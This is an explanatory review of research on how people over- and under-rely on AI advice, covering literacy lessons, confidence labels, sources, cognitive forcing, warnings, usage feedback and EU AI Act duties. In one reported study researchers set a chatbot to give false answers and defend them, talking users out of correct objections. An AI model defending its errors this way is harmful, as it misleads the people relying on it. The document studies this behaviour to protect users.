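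Borrowed knowledge directly explains only over-reliance, because people can't mistake an answer they have rejected for their own. It might also lead indirectly to under-reliance. *Too humble for words*, a paper about how heavily people depend on what others tell them, cites evidence that when people have internet access, they think they could answer more questions without it. People who overrate their knowledge in this way may not bother to ask a chatbot.

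As long as chatbots give long, confident answers whether they are right or wrong, misleading cues should also lead mainly to over-reliance. But if a correct answer was short or hesitant, the same cues would lead people to reject good advice. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues lost confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure". The researchers didn't test whether people noticed when they had rejected a correct answer.

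Lack of knowledge explains both errors equally well. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right won't realise that they have accepted a wrong one or rejected a right one.

A lack of feedback also keeps people from noticing both over-reliance and under-reliance, but it probably hides under-reliance better. Suppose a chatbot recommends a cheaper way to insulate a house and the owner rejects it. If the owner's own plan works, they have no reason to find out what the other method would have cost. If they had followed bad advice instead, they might have noticed that the house was cold. People who reject advice may also stop asking for it, so they get no further chance to learn that it was good, while people who follow too much advice keep seeing the results.

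Jones and colleagues removed this difference by showing participants the right answer whether or not they had followed the adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was right on the fifth question for about half of the participants, and about a quarter of those rejected its answer. They immediately learned of their mistake, which rarely happens when someone wrongly ignores a chatbot at home.

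## Does knowing more about AI protect people?

If people miss bad advice partly because they lack knowledge, teaching them about AI might help. "Knowing about AI" can mean understanding how the systems work and fail, or just using them often. People can easily confuse both with expertise in the task and with the habit of thinking hard before answering. A radiologist who has never used a chatbot may notice that it has misread a scan when a programmer who fully understands the software does not.

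Questionnaires on AI literacy often mix knowledge of AI with habits of using it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people reported how skilfully they use AI, whether they always follow ethical principles when using it, how often they use chatbots and how familiar they are with chatbots' limitations. A conscientious daily user could score well without knowing when a chatbot is likely to be wrong.

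### What short lessons change

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT, while the other also explained how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

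Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a longer and more practical lesson with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned how LLMs produce wrong answers, then practised judging and improving prompts and replies. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

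An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: accepted wrong advice | 56% | 49% |
| Puppart and Aru: rejected right advice | 19% | 37%* |
| Clerc and colleagues: accepted a vague prompt | 67% | 52%* |
| Clerc and colleagues: accepted a good prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Clerc and colleagues: asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 28% | 59%* |
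| Clerc and colleagues: final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4* |

The Estonian students who read the longer text accepted less advice, both right and wrong, and there is no sign that they got better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted right advice 14 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 25 points for the other group. Their confidence in their answers was about the same. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not detectably better informed about its limitations, the knowledge most likely to help.

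The paper's title is too definite, though. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. The rise in under-reliance may also be partly due to the study's design. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer could then solve the puzzle themselves, but the researchers had removed that answer from the options. A student who declined a correct answer in order to check it, and would have reached the same answer, was therefore counted as rejecting good advice.

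The students also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice. Across both groups, they found it only 22 of 69 times. A lesson about chatbots can make someone suspicious of a solution without enabling them to find the right one.

The French workshop did better, perhaps because pupils practised rather than only reading. Pupils who attended also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's replies were right. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. It is also unclear whether the workshop made pupils more selective about prompts, since its effects on vague and good prompts did not differ significantly. Recognising an incomplete prompt is also different from recognising a false answer, and the researchers did not test whether pupils would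 check facts against other sources.

Older work has found more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust an LLM differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

Even lengthy training doesn't make people immune to wrong AI advice. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when the advice contained errors. All of them were trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

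Teaching people where a model tends to fail, instead of how it works, doesn't always help them predict its mistakes. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) described an LLM's failure patterns to people and asked them to predict when it would fail. They got better at this in some subjects and worse in four. One lesson was that the LLM usually succeeds on questions related to sociology, and people seem to have assumed the same about moral scenarios. Before the lesson, they expected the LLM to fail on 16 of the moral scenario questions, and afterwards on only 3.

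### Knowledge and confidence

Training can make people feel more knowledgeable. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of an LLM rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 vs. 51.4). The biggest gain was in self-rated understanding of data. They did not rate themselves significantly higher on recognising AI persuasion or on its influence, the two items closest to awareness of reliance.

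Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a mismatch between what people say they know about AI and what they can demonstrate. Among the French pupils, neither questionnaire scores on AI (r = .01) nor scores on general metacognition (r = .04) were related to performance on the science problems.

Self-rated knowledge of AI sometimes reflects real skill. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people who reported more AI literacy were better at recognising AI-generated videos, but they also overestimated their performance more. The same was true, to a smaller degree, of people who used generative AI more. Fernandes and colleagues likewise found a weak link between self-rated technical knowledge and overestimation on the LSAT problems.

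Knowledge may also help by making people more vigilant. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people with higher AI literacy checked more and suspended their critical judgment less. Literacy had no significant link to harmful over-reliance once the analysis took such habits into account, but holding checking constant would hide any protection that literacy provides by making people check. The researchers also did not assign literacy at random, so careful people may be more likely to learn about AI in the first place.

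### Who is keen to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of 301 people asked online expected this, while 17% expected the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

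Across 27 countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically keener to use it. The researchers measured individuals' knowledge with tests, not self-ratings. People with less knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, even though they also feared it more and thought it less capable and less ethical. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, people with more knowledge were keener to use AI.

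The results from Tully and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's keenest users, at least for some purposes, may include many people who know little about how it fails. However, wanting to use AI is not a mistake, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice.

### Who decides to check

In their experiment with factual questions, Yazan and colleagues also recorded which websites people visited. Checking was a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked.

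People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites. Familiarity with AI terms, which the researchers call chatbot literacy, did not predict who checked them, but people with more of it were more likely to get the answer right when the chatbot was wrong. Their odds of doing so were about 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in literacy.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with more AI literacy were not detectably less likely to end up agreeing with it (p = .37), which casts doubt on the researchers' claim that literacy protects against over-reliance. More literate people may have been better at finding the right answer once they had rejected the chatbot's, but that is a different, though useful, skill. Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, though this may not hold outside the experiment, because the researchers had picked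 questions on which online sources conflict.

Frequent users of chatbots reported more literacy (r = .41) but also more trust (r = .33). If both links are real, frequent use could both help and harm people, and the two effects might cancel out. One participant wrote: "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Other studies have found little sign that experience matters either way. In Bo and colleagues' study, how often participants used LLMs was unrelated to how much they relied on the advice. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), previous experience with LLMs did not predict whether people reversed a judgment after an LLM argued against it. People were more likely to reverse a judgment if they were unsure of it or found the question hard.

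Frequent users rate their knowledge of AI highly, yet Tully and colleagues found that people who score low on tests use AI more. Using a chatbot every day may make people feel that they understand it, which could explain both findings. This is only a guess, because no study here collected test scores, self-ratings and records of use from the same people.

### Knowing the subject, and knowing one's own skill

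Expertise in the task has protected people better, though far from completely. In a study Columbia DBMI described, wrong AI advice on skin conditions made laypeople, but not physicians, less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews results in which only the most experienced radiologists had much protection. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly, little better than inexperienced ones.

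*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with an LLM. When they had been wrong and the LLM was right, they took its advice 64% of the time. When they had been right and it was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. They gave up a right answer 65% of the time when the advice came with a supporting citation and 8% of the time when it didn't, though these two figures come from few cases, probably about 60 in all. So even people who know the subject can rely on a sign of quality, such as a citation, that wrong answers also have.

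People also need to know how good they are at the task. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions, with AI advice that was right on four of every six. Those who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less and missed more good advice. The researchers conclude that an inflated view of one's skill leads to under-reliance. But people estimated their scores after receiving the advice, so under-reliance could instead have led to the overestimates, because someone who rejects good advice gets a lower score and is then more likely to have overestimated it.

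Some participants then did a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. It made their estimates of their scores more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but people who had underestimated themselves did worse than before. He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI.

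Luck may be part of the explanation. People who score unusually low on the first six questions are more likely to have overestimated their score, and they tend to do better on the next six with or without the tutorial. The opposite holds for people who score unusually high. Overall, the tutorial did not significantly improve reliance.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seem to be a little better protected. They were less likely to follow wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments and slightly harder for an LLM to persuade in Jones and colleagues' study. But taking longer to think does not always help. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer accepted less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice.

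### What European law expects

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that supply AI systems, or use them in their work, to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty, giving the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The duty is still mandatory, but organisations don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of AI literacy, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The duty doesn't require anyone to teach members of the public who use AI themselves, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a rash.

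Article 14 deals with wrong reliance more directly. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law.

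An overseer can know about automation bias and still not notice it when making a particular decision. None of the training experiments covered here tested whether learning about the bias helps people notice it in their own decisions. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, so an overseer who has become wary of it might reject more good advice, as the Estonian students did.

Employers can largely choose what to teach staff. A short text on how LLMs work is probably the cheapest option, but the evidence that it works is poor, and it may mainly make staff feel better informed. Practice in questioning a chatbot's replies looks more promising. Knowing the subject they are asking about seems to protect people best, but that knowledge takes years to acquire.

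## Do warnings, explanations and extra effort reduce wrong reliance?

Instead of training users, designers can change how an AI presents its advice. They can add a warning, word the answer less confidently, show reasons and links, or make people do something before they accept it. These measures all leave the decision to the user. Anything that makes people warier will reduce over-reliance, so a fair test also has to measure how much good advice they reject. People rejected more good advice when Bo and colleagues withheld the final answer on the jars.

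### Answers that sound unsure

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether phrases expressing doubt make people more careful. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which was right on four of the questions. For one group, some answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A second group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", and a control group saw the same answers without any expression of doubt. A fourth group had no AI but could search the web.

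When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, users' agreement with it fell from 81% to 75% and their accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the first-person group did better than the control group when the AI was wrong and no worse when it was right, which suggests that first-person doubt reduced over-reliance.

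Expressing doubt looks less helpful when doubtful and plain answers are compared within each group. First-person doubt raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy from 33% to 48% on wrong answers and lowered it from 95% to 83% on right ones. Because the doubtful phrases appeared on both right and wrong answers, they didn't reliably show people which ones to reject. First-person doubt may have worked partly by making people check everything more carefully, since this group was also more accurate than the control group on wrong answers without a doubtful phrase (44% compared with 33%). However, the researchers did not test that difference.

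People who had a search engine but no AI got 74% right, so the best version only brought users back to about that level. It also made them less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25).

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, so each may rest on only about 25 judgments. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person expression of doubt, so nobody can say in general how much caution a phrase like "I'm not sure" will produce.

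### Confidence labels, accurate and misleading

Expressions of doubt should help more if they appear mainly on wrong answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, the researchers reversed the labels, and on the other five the label was medium.

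Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by 2 when they misled. The researchers compared the odds of each kind of error with the odds of the right choice, so a value above 1 means the error was more common.

| | Matching labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |

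Misleading labels made both errors more common, but they mainly made people reject good advice that was labelled as low confidence. A developer who worries only about overconfident chatbots would miss this problem.

In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, each label always appeared with the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. All the advice had a label, so the researchers couldn't test whether good labels are better than none.

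In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how informative an AI's confidence has to be. They showed 110 people 100 short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. People answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer. The AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by AUC, as in the LSAT studies.

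An ideal user follows the AI only when its confidence makes it more likely to be right than they are. If the user is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, Li and Steyvers show that the ideal user's accuracy is

$$h\left[a\,\Phi(r)+(1-a)\,\Phi(r+s)\right]+a\left[1-\Phi(r)\right], \qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(a)}{s}-\frac{s}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the AI's typical confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first term covers cases where the AI is not confident enough, so the user keeps their own answer. The second covers cases where the AI is right and confident enough for the user to follow. The last column of the table applies this formula to each group.

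| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People alone | People with the AI | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | .50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | .76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | .89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | .99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | .99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People used the confidence scores well, coming within about four points of the ideal. They can exceed it, because the ideal is calculated as if users were equally sure of all their answers. An AI that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence scores showed when it was wrong, helped people more than a more accurate AI with less reliable scores.

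Chatbot users may benefit less than these results suggest. Participants saw the right answer after every animation, so they could learn how informative the AI's confidence was. The LLMs that Steyvers and colleagues tested had an AUC close to the .76 in the table. An AI at that level raised people's accuracy by 14 points, compared with 10 points for an AI whose confidence was uninformative. The reported results also cover only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from less over-reliance and how much from less under-reliance.

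### Reasons and links

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an LLM's answer, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the LLM.

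| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| LLM wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

(People followed bare answers more often when they were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people follow right answers more often, by 11 points, and wrong answers too, by 5 points, so their accuracy rose slightly overall. The paper still treats this increase in reliance mainly as a danger. Showing sources worked better because it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the drop in over-reliance.

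Neither explanations nor sources made people more aware of their mistakes. When the LLM was wrong, people's average confidence in their final answers was 4.9 out of 7 with the answer alone, 5.5 with an explanation and 5.4 with sources. Sources helped people avoid some errors but made them more confident in their answers, 68% of which were still wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) also never opened a source link. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, and even they went along with the wrong answer in most cases.

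The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate and relevant pages. A link can expose an error only if the page contradicts the answer and the user reads the page. Otherwise, the link may make a wrong answer more persuasive, as citations did in the study of 46 physicians.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still followed 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study doesn't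 show whether a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing uses the interface to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice, depending on which of the three forcing methods they were given.

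When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with it. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing methods did not differ detectably.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient to remove, which was 56% without it and 57% with it. Accuracy on the quarter of questions with wrong advice rose from 8% to 27%. For the overall figures to be so close, accuracy on the other three quarters must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Under-reliance must therefore have risen, although the researchers did not report it.

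Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. That is true of the complete decision, but accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove after wrong advice rose by similar amounts in people who enjoy such thinking (from 8% to 29%) and people who don't (from 9% to 26%).

Forcing people to think about a long draft is harder than forcing them to think about a single recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review five pieces of AI writing, including a summary of product reviews and a set of council minutes. Each piece came with the AI's plan for writing it, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in one step. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group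 did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions were the least likely to miss a planted error and the least likely to object to a sound plan. Their over-reliance was significantly lower than in the what-if group (p = .008), but not significantly lower than in the group with no exercise. The paper's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore depends mainly on a comparison with the what-if exercise, which may have done harm.

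The paper's adjusted statistical analysis ranks the groups in the opposite order, with the assumptions group significantly less accurate than the group that did no exercise. It also reverses which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments. If they did, the corrected analysis would support looking for assumptions, even compared with doing no exercise. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

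### When the assistant puts in the effort

Some kinds of effort make people less careful later. Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they give advice, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects what people do with the advice. The study gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that must be in place within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, for example whether they would install the lock themselves. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. One lock, for example, suited people who wanted to install it themselves but took two weeks to arrive.

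The questions led people to accept more recommendations unchanged, both sound ones (from 61% to 76%) and faulty ones (from 39% to 52%). People also spent less time reading the recommendations (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and felt less need to double-check them. Their general trust in the assistant did not detectably change.

The extra acceptance is partly good, because the recommendations suited people's preferences better. Zheng and colleagues avoid calling it over-reliance, since people could ask for changes as a matter of taste. But being asked about a topic also seems to have made people less careful about it. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on a topic they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They may have felt that the topic was settled, or just liked seeing their own choice in the recommendation.

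Many of these participants thought of themselves as careful. Of the 180, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

A friendly tone can have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot and found that they trusted it more when its style was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (Penn State's account of the study, McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine that lacks human judgment.

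### Warnings that people stop noticing

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to get people to check a chatbot's answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to press it, and the rest had to press it before continuing. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust in the chatbot and that only people who pressed the button trusted it less. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it.

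People who choose to check may already have doubts, so the button may not explain the whole effect. The researchers also showed people only false information and asked how credible it seemed, so the experiment can't show whether checking would restore trust in a true answer that people had doubted.

The icon failed the first time people saw it. Warnings also usually suffer from habituation, meaning that people respond less the more often they see them. Bo and colleagues expected this to weaken their disclaimer, but none of the experiments here tested it properly. Liao and Sundar's participants had one exchange with the chatbot, and Kim and colleagues' participants saw eight answers in each experiment. Even the 100 animations in Li and Steyvers' experiment took only about half an hour.

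People have good reason to ignore a warning that appears under every answer, because it doesn't help them decide which answers to check. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten warnings are false alarms. Suppose a better warning appeared on 7 of every 10 wrong answers and 1 of every 10 right ones. In 100 answers, people would see 16 warnings, 7 of them justified. They would have less reason to ignore these warnings. But three errors would carry no warning, and people might take the lack of one as a guarantee that the answer is right.

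Compulsory steps may also become less effective over time, since people can learn to click through them without thinking. Ghosh and colleagues found a mildly encouraging result: participants who had to examine one assumption per task usually examined more than one, even though they did five tasks in about an hour. People who use such a system daily for months could behave very differently.

### General caution or better judgment?

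The published rates for some of these measures are enough to separate sensitivity ($d'$) from general reluctance to follow advice ($c$). Each cell gives the value without the measure, then with it. The figures for cognitive forcing use the estimated accuracy on questions where the advice was right.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | 1.26 → 1.29 | −0.79 → −0.59 |
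| Impersonal doubt (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | 1.18 → 0.91 | −1.04 → −0.50 |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 0.22 → 0.49 | −0.47 → −0.19 |
| Explanations (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | −0.33 → −0.17 | −0.61 → −0.86 |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | −0.33 → 0.15 | −0.61 → −0.55 |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.00 → −0.38 |

These figures are rough, and the tasks differed so much that only comparisons along a row mean much. Phrases expressing doubt mainly made people more reluctant to follow the AI. Explanations and clarifying questions made them less reluctant and improved their judgment slightly at most. Sources improved judgment the most and hardly changed reluctance. Cognitive forcing seems to have improved judgment a little and made people more reluctant.

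Whether making people more reluctant to follow AI advice helps depends on how often the AI is right. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, forcing would raise their overall accuracy by about 7 points. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower their accuracy by between 2 and 3 points. A measure that worked well with an older, less accurate model could therefore reduce accuracy with a newer one.

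Users often prefer the versions that protect them least. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. The average differences between versions were small, though. People found the forcing versions more complex, but they did not trust them significantly less or say they wanted to use them significantly less. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated advice as more useful when its label was high than when it was low (2.48 compared with 1.87 out of 4). Whether the labels matched the quality of the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 when they did and 2.09 when they didn't).

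But some measures help without people disliking them. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people thought answers with sources were much better justified than answers without them, and sources also reduced both kinds of error. People spent more time when they were given sources, especially when the LLM was wrong, but nothing forced them to.

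## How can a tool help users who do not notice their own reliance?

Many safeguards work only if users suspect a problem. Someone who feels no doubt has little reason to open a source link or press a button that checks the answer. Warnings and cognitive forcing do reach these users, but they can also make people reject good advice.

Other approaches depend less on users' self-awareness. A tool can check people's behavior for signs of over-reliance, or show them how they have been using it. Developers can also train models to give less misleading answers, and test how people rely on a product before releasing it.

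### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such signs in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, put 11 errors in the summary and offer 20 pieces of false travel information. The chatbot defended these errors if participants questioned them.

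In the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work. In the ranking tasks, they measured it by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group windows with similar behavior. They kept 54 groups, of which 18 came from people whose over-reliance was significantly higher or lower than other people's. They described five patterns from these.

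| Task | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Trip and summary | – | Read through the task page near the start |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot before placing each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then placed several items in a row |
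| Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small edits at precise points |
| Ranking | Paused for a long time, then typed a question to the chatbot | – |

The last pattern is the most surprising, because pausing and asking questions looks like careful behaviour. One person raised a good objection to the chatbot's ranking: "But there is no air on the moon?" Some of these people had noticed that something was wrong, but they took their doubts to the chatbot and its answers persuaded them to drop the objection. A detector that treated hesitation as a sign of care would miss these users. However, only nine people showed this pattern.

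Liu and colleagues do not report how accurately the patterns identify people who over-rely, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. They compared each group of windows with separate test data but kept only the groups whose average over-reliance was similar in both sets, so that similarity is not evidence that the method works. Windows from the same person also overlap and share one over-reliance score, so a few people could make a pattern look stronger than it is.

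A more basic problem is that the chatbot's answers were full of errors, so people who copied more text were bound to copy more errors. With a reliable chatbot, the same copying might just save time. The patterns may therefore identify heavy reliance, whether or not it is a mistake. To identify mistaken reliance, a detector would also need an estimate of when the chatbot was probably wrong, and a tool with that estimate could simply show it to the user.

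Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if over-reliance were rare. Suppose people over-rely in 50 of every 1,000 sessions, and a detector flags 80% of those sessions and 20% of the others. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, about one in six, would be justified, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

Detecting the five patterns would also raise serious privacy concerns. All five depend partly on what people do in the document they are working on, which a chatbot normally can't see, so a company would have to monitor the document as well as the chat. It might not have to store the words, since the researchers' analysis used measures such as the number of keys pressed and the length of the pasted text. But many people would object to software that records how long they hesitate over a medical form.

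Liu and colleagues suggested ways for a tool to respond, but did not test them. Some are mild, such as highlighting the names and numbers in pasted text so that people check them. Others would be very annoying, such as limiting how fast people can scroll.

### Feedback on one's own use

A tool can also describe people's behaviour to them and let them decide what to do about it. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in the fractions experiment described earlier. Their assistant gave hints by default and the full answer only when people asked for it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short LLM-written note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about the way they worked. The LLM had instructions not to praise people, blame them or tell them to use the assistant less.

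Other participants got a reward scheme instead. A correct answer earned them 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both the notes and the reward scheme.

| | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
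|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward scheme | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant and both | 10% | 64% |

People who got feedback asked for fewer full answers and did better on the test. The reward scheme had no significant effect on either. Feedback didn't change how many people ever asked for a full answer (38%, compared with 39% with the assistant alone), but it lowered the chance that someone who had asked for one would ask for the next one too, from 70% to 56%.

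The evidence that feedback improved learning is weaker than the evidence that it changed behaviour. The researchers had predicted both effects, so they used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. In their simpler analysis, feedback reduced requests for full answers by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 9. It raised test scores by about 5 points, but that interval runs from just below zero to 11. Access to the assistant had also not significantly lowered scores, so the experiment didn't clearly show a harm that feedback could repair.

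Feedback made no detectable difference to how well people predicted their test scores or told their right answers from their wrong ones. So people can change how they use an AI, and perhaps learn more, without getting better at judging their own performance. Designers may therefore be able to help people with poor self-awareness without fixing it first. But the researchers did not ask participants how often they had requested full answers, so the feedback may have made people more aware of their reliance without making them better at judging their performance.

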